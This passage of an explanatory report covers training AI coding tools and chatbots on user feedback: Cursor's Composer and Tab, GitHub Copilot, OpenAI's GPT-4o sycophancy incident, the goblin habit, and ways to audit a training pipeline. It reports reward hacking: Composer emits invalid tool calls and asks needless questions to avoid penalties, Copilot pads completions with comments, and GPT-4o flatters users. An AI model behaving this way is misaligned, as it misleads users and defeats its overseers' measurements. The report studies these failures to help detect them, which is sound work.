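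The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Jain and colleagues don't say whether they compared the two models in an A/B test. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* reports GitHub's A/B tests of a similar feature, next edit suggestions. The last column below multiplies the changes in number of suggestions and acceptance rate, assuming that users made the same number of requests.

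| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In three of the four releases, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to dismiss. This is a useful improvement, though a 28% higher acceptance rate sounds like a larger one.

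A company can raise the acceptance rate a good deal without improving any suggestions, by hiding those that users seem likely to reject. Mozannar and colleagues estimate that if Copilot had hidden 53% of the suggestions in their test data this way, acceptance would have risen from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they say this is probably an overestimate. Subtracting the hidden suggestions that users would have accepted gives about 38%.

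### Composer's five-hour loop

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, a Cursor model that carries out whole coding tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. The tests don't depend on how users react, though Cursor wrote them itself.

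Cursor's main measures of success are whether the agent's edit stays in the user's code and whether the user follows up with a complaint. A/B tests of Composer 1.5 showed modest gains, with edits persisting 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups falling by 3.13% and responses coming 10.3% faster. Cursor doesn't state in the post how long an edit had to last, or how much each signal counts in the reward. Elsewhere, Cursor describes using a "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's proposed changes still in the code after fixed intervals, to A/B test the software around its models.

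In a training loop this fast, the model learns mostly from users' early reactions. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will be judging a finished result.

### Avoiding the penalty

During training, Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands with which the model reads a file or runs a program. Cursor discarded examples with invalid calls, so they received no reward, and Composer began to produce such calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Negative rewards made ordinary failures less likely, and invalid calls took their place. This explains the behavior without any intention, although Jackson and colleagues call it deliberate.

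As with Tab, a reward of zero is better than an expected loss. Cursor designed Tab to work this way, but here the zero came from discarding broken calls, which looks like routine data cleaning. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping those calls as negative examples.

The second habit was asking clarifying questions instead of editing code. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and asking a question avoids the risk of a penalty for bad code. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward made asking always safer than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The team noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of edits. Cursor doesn't explain the quirk, the change, or how it found the broken tool calls.

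Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also easier to catch, because users who need work done notice when the assistant stops doing it. That fits both of their examples. The argument is less convincing for code that works today and fails next month, since the user has nothing to complain about when her reaction is collected. Automated tests don't remove the problem either. Cursor reports unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5, which it trained partly on synthetic tasks with tests as the reward.

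### From acceptance to retained code at GitHub

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suppose each line of a suggestion has an independent 80% chance of being right, and a programmer accepts a suggestion only if every line is right. She accepts 80% of one-line suggestions and 33% of five-line ones, so rewarding the acceptance rate favours single lines. But a five-line suggestion gives her 1.6 accepted lines on average, twice as many as a one-line suggestion.

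Mozannar and colleagues found signs of this bias in real data. They trained a model to predict acceptance from Copilot's logs, then gave it correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut off at every possible point. When the prompt included at least one line of the solution, the model ranked a fragment from the first fifth of the remaining code highest for more than 60 problems. For at least 40 problems, the highest-ranked fragment was a single token. The bias may partly reflect the short suggestions that Copilot was showing.

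GitHub now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code. It reports that its newer completion model increased this number by 20% and had a 12% higher acceptance rate. Rewarding length can encourage padding, and an early version trained by reinforcement learning filled its completions with comments, which add length at little risk because they don't affect how a program runs. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments.

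The training reward doesn't always come from user reactions. For next edit suggestions, GitHub uses a large reasoning model to grade each edit against written criteria, and those grades provide the reward. Acceptance matters later, in the A/B tests GitHub uses to choose which candidate model to release. Over the summer of 2025, nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the May model. For ordinary completions, GitHub's *Copilot code completion now uses the GPT-4.1 Copilot model* (2025) mentions reinforcement learning "based on your feedback" but doesn't specify which feedback.

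GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) widened the data the company can train on to include conversations and suggestions from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans from 24 April 2026, unless the user opts out. The change doesn't apply to Business and Enterprise customers, or to students and teachers with free Pro access, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*. The data GitHub may use includes outputs a user accepted or modified, the surrounding code, file names and thumbs ratings. GitHub excludes private repositories "at rest", but it can still train on code that Copilot processes while someone works in a private repository.

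To support the change, GitHub cites a rise in acceptance of suggestions in several programming languages after it trained on data from Microsoft employees. This shows that the training made developers more likely to accept suggestions, but not that it made the code better. GitHub also doesn't state in its policy whether it uses accepted suggestions as examples to imitate, as labels or only as test results.

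### What acceptance says about the programmer

Whether a suggestion is accepted depends on the developer as well as the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 interactions from a large technology company. Its small predictor, which relied heavily on the editor version and the developer's past acceptance rate, was right 92% of the time on a balanced test set. A large language model asked directly was right about 49% of the time, no better than chance.

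Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion also depends on what she is doing at the time. In an earlier study of 21 people, Mozannar and colleagues could predict acceptance with 62% accuracy from Copilot's logs, and with 84% once they also knew whether the person was, say, thinking or checking a suggestion. Someone concentrating on another problem may ignore good code. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, an open reimplementation of Cursor's approach, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. A careful reader could easily take longer. She might also type out the idea herself, and the useful suggestion would then be penalized.

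Acceptance may also be losing its value as a sign of human judgement. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, citing Cursor's data, reports that the share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual check rose from 10% to about 40% in a month. If nobody has read an edit, the fact that it was kept is weak evidence of approval.

### What surviving code can hide

Code that developers keep is a stronger signal than a click to accept it, because later work has had a chance to expose its faults. Independent research suggests that many faults still last. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automated code checkers on 302,600 AI-authored commits (saved sets of changes) in 6,299 public repositories, comparing the code before and after each commit. They found 484,366 new issues, mostly maintainability problems such as unused variables, and 22.7% of the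 issues they could track were still in the latest version. The commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. About 14% of the issues in a hand-checked sample were false alarms. The study didn't compare AI commits with human ones, so it doesn't show that AI code is worse.

A bug can outlast many training cycles. In one of their cases, an agent called Devin used an undefined variable in a popular project, which made the program fail whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later, by which time Composer would have gone through about 200 training cycles. Security faults can stay hidden even longer, because the program runs normally until somebody attacks it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites Pearce and colleagues' earlier finding that roughly 40% of Copilot's completions in security-relevant scenarios were vulnerable, though studies of programmers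 using such assistants partly conflict.

Survival is also hard to measure. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines in 215 repositories and repeated the analysis in 88 ways. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed developers modifying its code sooner, but only three still showed this after accounting for how lines in one repository often change together. The same problem could affect Cursor's persistence figures if many edits come from one user or project, and Cursor doesn't say how it handles this.

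Evidence on whole projects is less favourable than the companies' figures. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* compared projects that adopted Cursor with projects that didn't. According to a summary by Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, it found a temporary gain in speed and a lasting rise in code complexity across 807 repositories. Because the study examined the effect of adopting Cursor, it can't show whether training on user reactions made the code more or less complex.

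None of these signals covers work that people no longer give to the assistant. Suppose users hand an agent equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and 80% of its edits persist on the easy ones but only 40% on the hard ones. The overall rate is 60%. If discouraged users stop assigning half of the hard tasks, the rate rises to 67%, although the agent hasn't improved. In an A/B test, a version that discouraged users from assigning hard tasks could therefore score higher than one that didn't.

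## Two OpenAI incidents traced to reward signals

People may enjoy a fault in how a chatbot talks before they object to it, whereas a programmer notices when her assistant stops editing code. OpenAI has publicly explained two faults of this kind, the flattery in the April 2025 ChatGPT update and a habit of mentioning goblins that grew from late 2025. It traced the goblin habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality.

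### The update of 24–25 April 2025

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over two days. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention that when a user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a more disturbing report, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly.

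Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Fortune pointed out that the withdrawn version contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which says they should not flatter users. OpenAI had therefore written down the right goal, but its training still moved the model away from it.

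### What changed in training

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to its training separately, then combines the promising ones in a single update. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the changes "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. OpenAI believes they together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not disclose what that signal measures or how much weight the clicks received.

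Changes that each make a model slightly more flattering can have a large effect together. Suppose a model would give frank and flattering answers equally often, but the primary reward scores frank ones a point higher. Under the ideal RLHF solution with β = 0.5, 12% of its answers flatter. If three changes each shift the reward difference by 0.4 points towards flattery, any one of them raises that share to 23%, and all three raise it to 60%. A company that tested each change only for mathematics and general helpfulness could miss the small increases and then be surprised by the large one. The real changes may not all have worked through the reward, since memory and fresher data also alter what the model reads.

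OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published the longer explanation, which describes several interacting causes, on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. Their account agrees with OpenAI's about the direction of the error but leaves out the other changes that OpenAI thinks may have mattered.

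The incident is good evidence that user ratings were part of the reward for a model that then became noticeably more sycophantic, but it can't show how much of the change the ratings caused. Unlike Han and colleagues at Meta, OpenAI has not published a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without the reward, or measurements of sycophancy before and after the April update.

### How the update passed its tests

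OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users. In-house experts talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test.

None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so the problem was already known and could be measured.

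The A/B test could not fill this gap because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The model had been trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a good result could show that the training had achieved its aim without showing that the aim was right. Like Meta's engagement test, the A/B test was unlikely to catch a fault that made people like the model more.

User reactions also influenced which finished model OpenAI released. By April 2025, the share of people returning to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for its product team. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful of the best on users. Four employees told them that users preferred the responses of a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. HH became the April update. User approval may therefore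 have favoured flattery both during training and when OpenAI chose which version to release.

Accounts of the experts' doubts differ. OpenAI says some testers felt the model was slightly off, but were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH had felt off to the team. According to the Times, HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts are compatible if the Slack discussion took place outside formal testing, but if the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's description suggests.

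OpenAI then had to decide whether subjective doubts should outweigh good test results and satisfied users. It released the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Trial users liked the model, but the public soon mocked it. One likely reason for the difference is that people posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they typed, as Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) recalls. A bakery owner who sees only her own conversation may think her plan earned the praise, but she is less likely to think so after seeing the same chatbot admire a soggy cereal café. The loudest critics may also have been a minority, but OpenAI hasn't said what share of users disliked the update.

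### User preferences before April

The rollback didn't end the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to a version from late March known internally as GG. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. They report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Since GG predates the reward added in April, that reward can't explain all of GPT-4o's flattery.

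Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI had trained on other user preferences for much longer. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how ChatGPT showed users two responses millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal, a method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Low (2025) reprints this account in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

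People who worked on early versions of GPT-4o told the Journal that training heavily on these signals did little to improve the model's results on internal tests of science or reasoning. But the model did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena. One of them called the rise in daily users a "wow" bump. Engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

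If this account is right, GPT-4o went through something close to the full loop. Users compared answers from one version, their choices helped train the next, and its popularity encouraged OpenAI to continue. But the evidence comes from unnamed insiders and doesn't show whether flattery increased with each update. OpenAI's two posts also leave the history of the thumbs ratings unclear. The April post describes them as a normal part of teaching its models, while the May post describes the reward based on them as an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings for something else, such as choosing examples.

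This longer history matters when people connect the incident with serious harm. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a Digital Trends summary of later Journal reporting, reports at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o. Many of the troubling conversations lasted for weeks or months, but the April update was in use for only about five days. The conversations may be evidence of GPT-4o's behaviour over a longer period, but they are weak evidence of the thumbs reward's effect. Whether the chatbot caused the crises is also disputed.

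### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat faults such as sycophancy and hallucination (the invention of false facts) as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was an expert's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It planned a trial phase for volunteers, better evaluations and public notes on each update's known limitations. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure this.

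The clearest technical change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy, using conversations representative of real use, and used the scores as a training reward. The table shows the results. The offline test used fixed messages that could provoke a sycophantic answer, and lower scores are better. The live figures come from a random sample of responses in early A/B tests.

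| Model | Offline sycophancy score | Change in live prevalence from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | Not stated |

These improvements are large, and the live figures show that they extended beyond prepared questions. But OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether testing and training used different graders. If they used the same one, the model might have learned partly to avoid the kinds of flattery that the grader detects. Research summarised by Digital Trends offers some independent support. A study involving City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. Neither result directly measures everyday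 flattery.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the safety tests it publishes. However, it still uses user reactions to train GPT-5's router, the component that decides which model answers a message. The router is trained continuously on signals that include users' preferences and when they switch models.

OpenAI also remained under pressure to please its users. Some found GPT-5 cold, so Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day (Fortune, 2026). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in an internal message in October 2025 that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

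Two months later Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and gave first place on LM Arena as an example goal. Schechner and colleagues interpret this as a call for more training on one-click feedback. OpenAI told them that it had adjusted its training to keep this feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Their interpretation and OpenAI's account can both be true, but Altman's request came from the same commercial interest that had favoured HH.

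This balance is hard to judge from outside OpenAI. On 29 October 2026, the company updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version released three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on OpenAI's mental-health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7. The specialist site Mixed noted that OpenAI's announcement included no comparative results on flattery, so readers could not tell whether the new version flattered users less. OpenAI had promised in 2025 that hallucination could block a launch, but had not said how much worse a model would have to get for that to happen.

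### The first goblins

After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI also promised users a choice of several default personalities. It later offered one called Nerdy, whose system prompt described a playful, wise mentor who was enthusiastic about science and undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how training for this personality led ChatGPT to often use small creatures in its metaphors.

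In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen ChatGPT use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses since the release, and "gremlin" 52% more common. These are relative increases and don't show how often either word appeared. OpenAI didn't find the level especially alarming.

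With GPT-5.4, both staff and users noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI compared parts of its traffic and found that Nerdy supplied 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI reasoned that the word should have spread more evenly if it had just become fashionable on the internet.

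The Nerdy prompt called for playful language, which explained part of the difference. But mentions of goblins also seemed to grow more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that teaches models to adopt a personality.

### Finding the reward responsible

The investigators used the coding agent Codex to compare responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had produced during reinforcement learning with other responses to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

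The 76.2% is a share of datasets. It doesn't mean that the reward caused 76.2% of goblin mentions, and it doesn't show how many extra points a mention added. OpenAI doesn't state how many datasets it examined, but 21 is the smallest number that gives 76.2%. With 21, the reward would have favoured creature words in 16. If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, it would favour them in 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

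Comparing responses to the same task was sensible because it avoids the differences between kinds of conversation that confounded Meta's heart classifier. But the comparison can't separate the effect of goblins on the reward from the effect of the style around them. A response that mentions goblins is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. By the covariance rule, this would be enough to spread goblins even if the word itself didn't raise the reward. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures. It could test this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in otherwise identical responses and scoring them again, but it doesn't describe such a test.

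### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of its mentions of goblins occurred without that prompt. To find out why, the investigators tracked how often the model used creature words during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Suppose that at the start of training, 100 in 10,000 responses in the Nerdy personality mention a goblin, compared with 1 in 10,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses. If both rates triple, they reach 300 and 3 in 10,000. Most ordinary users would never see a goblin mentioned, and those who did would have no reason to connect it with a personality they had not chosen.

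A likely reason is that every personality uses the same weights, and only the prompt differs. An adjustment that makes a word more likely after one prompt can also make it more likely after others. OpenAI concludes that the evidence, taken together, suggests transfer from the Nerdy training. The matching increases support this fairly well. Retraining the model without the Nerdy reward would provide stronger evidence, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

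OpenAI also describes how the habit could grow through the training data. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses happen to mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often in the responses it generates during training. When OpenAI reuses some of these responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate them, including the mentions of goblins.

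Users' ratings play no part in this loop. Users chose the Nerdy personality, and their complaints helped start the investigation, but OpenAI doesn't mention their clicks or logged conversations as a source of the goblins. A decision about an optional feature can therefore affect everyone's chatbot without any user approving of the result.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were relevant. The search confirms that the habit had reached a later model's training data. It doesn't show how much those examples contributed, and OpenAI gives no count. Since such fine-tuning alone seldom amplified traits in Roe and colleagues' experiments, the reward may have made goblins more common, while the reused examples passed the habit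 on to the later model.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's reasoning version. The traffic figures suggest that total goblin mentions across ChatGPT would have fallen by about 66% if responses to former Nerdy users then mentioned goblins as rarely as responses to everyone else. Retiring the personality couldn't remove the remaining mentions, because the model produced them without the Nerdy prompt.

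OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the investigators found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality, which is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the personality that had produced it. Cursor can replace a faulty version of Composer within hours, but if a company trains its next large model while users are still testing the current one, it may pass on a fault before anyone has found its cause.

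When OpenAI's employees tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed its references to goblins. The company added an instruction never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Outsiders found this instruction before OpenAI had explained it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. Gizmodo reported that Barron Roth, a Google employee, had posted a search of his own chat logs, which showed that an agent running on GPT-5.5 had used the word "goblin" several times in one day.

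Roth's logs are independent evidence of the habit but not of its cause. OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can check whether it mentions goblins, but only the company can examine the reward scores and the fine-tuning data. OpenAI's post is the only source for the explanation, and it gives no results from a model trained after the company removed the reward. In the GPT-4o case, journalists could at least compare OpenAI's posts with what more than 40 current and former employees told them.

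## How a company can audit its own loop

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward only after GPT-5.5 had begun training, so that model picked up the habit too. A company can look for such faults earlier by checking each stage of its pipeline, from the choice of conversations to the finished model. Outsiders can't do most of these checks, because only the company has the logs, the reward scores and the intermediate versions of its models.

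| Check | What it can detect | What the company must keep | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected conversations against eligible ones | Topics, users or products with too large or small a share | Source and selection probability of every example | Some conversations had no chance of selection |
| Preference data described in words | Traits that preferred answers share | Pairs of answers and people's choices | Traits occur together, and the automatic labels contain errors |
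| Persona vectors | Responses that express a trait such as sycophancy | The selected responses and the model's weights | The vector covers only one side of the trait |
| Influence functions | Labels that teach a reward model the wrong thing | The labels and a small set of trusted examples | The trusted examples differ from the training data |
| Edited pairs of responses | Features that raise the reward | The reward model | The edit changes more than one feature |
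| Matched training runs | The effect of one signal or data source | The data and settings of each run | The effect depends on everything else in the training |
| Users and prompts outside the loop | Slow change over many versions | Old versions and a fixed prompt set | The group is too small, or the prompts leak into training |
| Checkpoints | The training stage at which a behaviour appears | A copy of the model after each stage | Several things change between stages |

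### Where each example came from

Data lineage is a record of where a training example came from and how it entered the training set. For the bakery conversation, it would include the product, the date, the model version that wrote the answers, the selection rule, and whether the company used the conversation as a prompt, an example to imitate or a label. Searching the fine-tuning data for "goblin", as OpenAI did, shows how many examples contain the word, and a lineage record would also show how many of those began as responses in the Nerdy personality.

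The record should include each conversation's probability of selection, which is easy to forget and hard to work out later. If a random draw takes 5% of all conversations and a quota then keeps half of the cooking conversations in that sample, each cooking conversation had a 2.5% chance of selection. If a score threshold is used, conversations below it had no chance.

With these records, the company can compare the selected conversations with all eligible traffic by topic, language, length or model version. Differences can be the intended result of quotas, so the comparison is most useful for finding unintended ones, like the fourfold excess of role-play and romantic prompts at Meta.

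The probabilities also let the company use a lopsided sample to estimate what happened across all its traffic. Suppose a product has 900,000 practical conversations and 100,000 emotional ones, and the company samples 1% of the practical ones and 5% of the emotional ones, which gives it 9,000 and 5,000. If the chatbot flatters the user in 10% of practical conversations and 40% of emotional ones, 2,900 of the 14,000 sampled conversations contain flattery, or 21%, while the true rate across all conversations is 13%.

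Inverse-probability weighting corrects the estimate by counting each conversation 1/p times, where p is its probability of selection. Each practical conversation counts 100 times and each emotional one 20 times:

(900 × 100 + 2,000 × 20) / (9,000 × 100 + 5,000 × 20) = 130,000 / 1,000,000 = 13%.

Suppose there are also 200,000 temporary chats, which the company never samples. Their p is zero, so weighting can't account for them, and the estimate stays at 13% however many of them contain flattery. The true rate for all 1.2 million conversations is 10.8% if none of them do and 27.5% if all of them do, and the sampled conversations can't narrow that range. If a filter rather than a privacy setting causes the gap, the company can close it by keeping a random one in a thousand of the rejected conversations, for measurement only.

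Very small selection probabilities can also make the estimate unreliable. A conversation that had a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection counts 100,000 times, so one odd exchange can greatly change the estimate.

Ratings are harder to correct than samples, because users decide whether to click and the company can only guess the probability that they will. It might estimate that probability from the topic and length of the conversation. But if dissatisfied users are less likely to click than satisfied users whose conversations have the same topic and length, weights based on the estimate will be wrong. Asking a random sample of users for a rating would help, though some of them won't answer.

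### Putting preference data into words

A reward model can predict which of two answers people will choose without showing why they choose it. Several research teams have built tools that look for the reasons in the data before any training.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses an existing method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles. It starts from people's choices and searches for a short list of principles that would reproduce them. A language model reads each pair of answers and the person's choice, then proposes explanations, such as a preference for the more polite answer. The program groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group and checks how often each predicts the actual choices. It drops those that don't help predict the choices and, by default, those that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs.

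To test whether such a list captures preferences that a language model doesn't already have, the researchers reversed every choice in a set of 648 human judgements. They drew up the list from half of the judgements and tested it on the other half. A language model picking the better answer without the list matched 34% of the reversed choices, while one following the list matched 61%. Quite different lists can fit the same data about equally well, so a company shouldn't treat any one list as the reason for people's choices.

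A company that already suspects a trait can test it directly. In Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, a language model marks which answer in each pair shows more of a given trait, and the tool compares these marks with people's choices. Its measure is

strength = κ × relevance,

where relevance is the share of pairs in which the answers differ on the trait, and κ (Cohen's kappa) is agreement beyond chance. Suppose one answer is clearly longer in 90% of pairs, and people choose the longer one in 59% of those. With a chance level of 50%, κ is (0.59 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.18, and the strength is 0.16.

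Findeis and colleagues measured the same strength for longer answers in 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena. Structured formatting scored 0.17, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. Admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05, and ending with a follow-up question −0.03. Training a model on these choices could therefore make it sound more confident and ask fewer questions. In another dataset, experts favoured long answers less strongly (0.30 to 0.32) than non-experts did (0.37), and GPT-4 Turbo favoured them most (0.38). Replacing the human judges with GPT-4 Turbo would have made this bias slightly worse.

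Both tools depend on a person or language model thinking of the right trait. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead finds traits in the data. It converts the two answers in each comparison into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder describes each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model names the features, and a regression estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held equal.

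Some of the features would have been hard to guess. In Community Alignment, one of the seven datasets Movva and colleagues analysed, answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism won 12 percentage points more often. In LM Arena data, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. The researchers relabelled the harmful examples behind this preference against refusals and retrained the reward model. Its safety score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose by 37% with no loss of general performance.

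They also distinguish the preferences people express from those a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair flatter the user, people can't choose a frank one, and the company will find no preference for frankness. This matters for a loop because a chatbot that has become uniformly flattering produces such pairs. The company can check whether the answers in each pair differ in frankness before it pays anyone to label them.

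These descriptions are incomplete. The features captured about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance. Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, because the numbers they use are unlikely to encode correctness. The method may therefore have trouble separating agreement with a true belief from agreement with a false one, the distinction that matters most for sycophancy. All three tools also need two answers to the same prompt, which thumbs-up clicks don't provide.

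### Looking inside the model for a trait

Persona vectors need only single responses. Researchers at Anthropic introduced them in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method step by step. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers prompt the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to show its opposite. A second model checks that the responses really do so. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

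v = average(h | trait) − average(h | opposite).

Real lists have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (3, 1) for flattering responses and (1, 1) for frank ones, subtracting gives the vector (2, 0), so only the first number matters. A logged response with activations (2.5, 4) then scores as more flattering than one with (1.2, 4). A company can score every response it plans to use for fine-tuning and have people read the highest-scoring ones. Lambert describes persona vectors as a way to monitor a model's traits without retraining it, so the company could also track the score from version to version.

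That use requires a vector whose meaning stays fairly stable as the model changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found some support for this in OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion weights. Vectors for sycophancy and other traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Adding these early vectors to the finished chat model's activations still strengthened the corresponding traits. But this doesn't show that a vector can identify which training examples will produce a trait.

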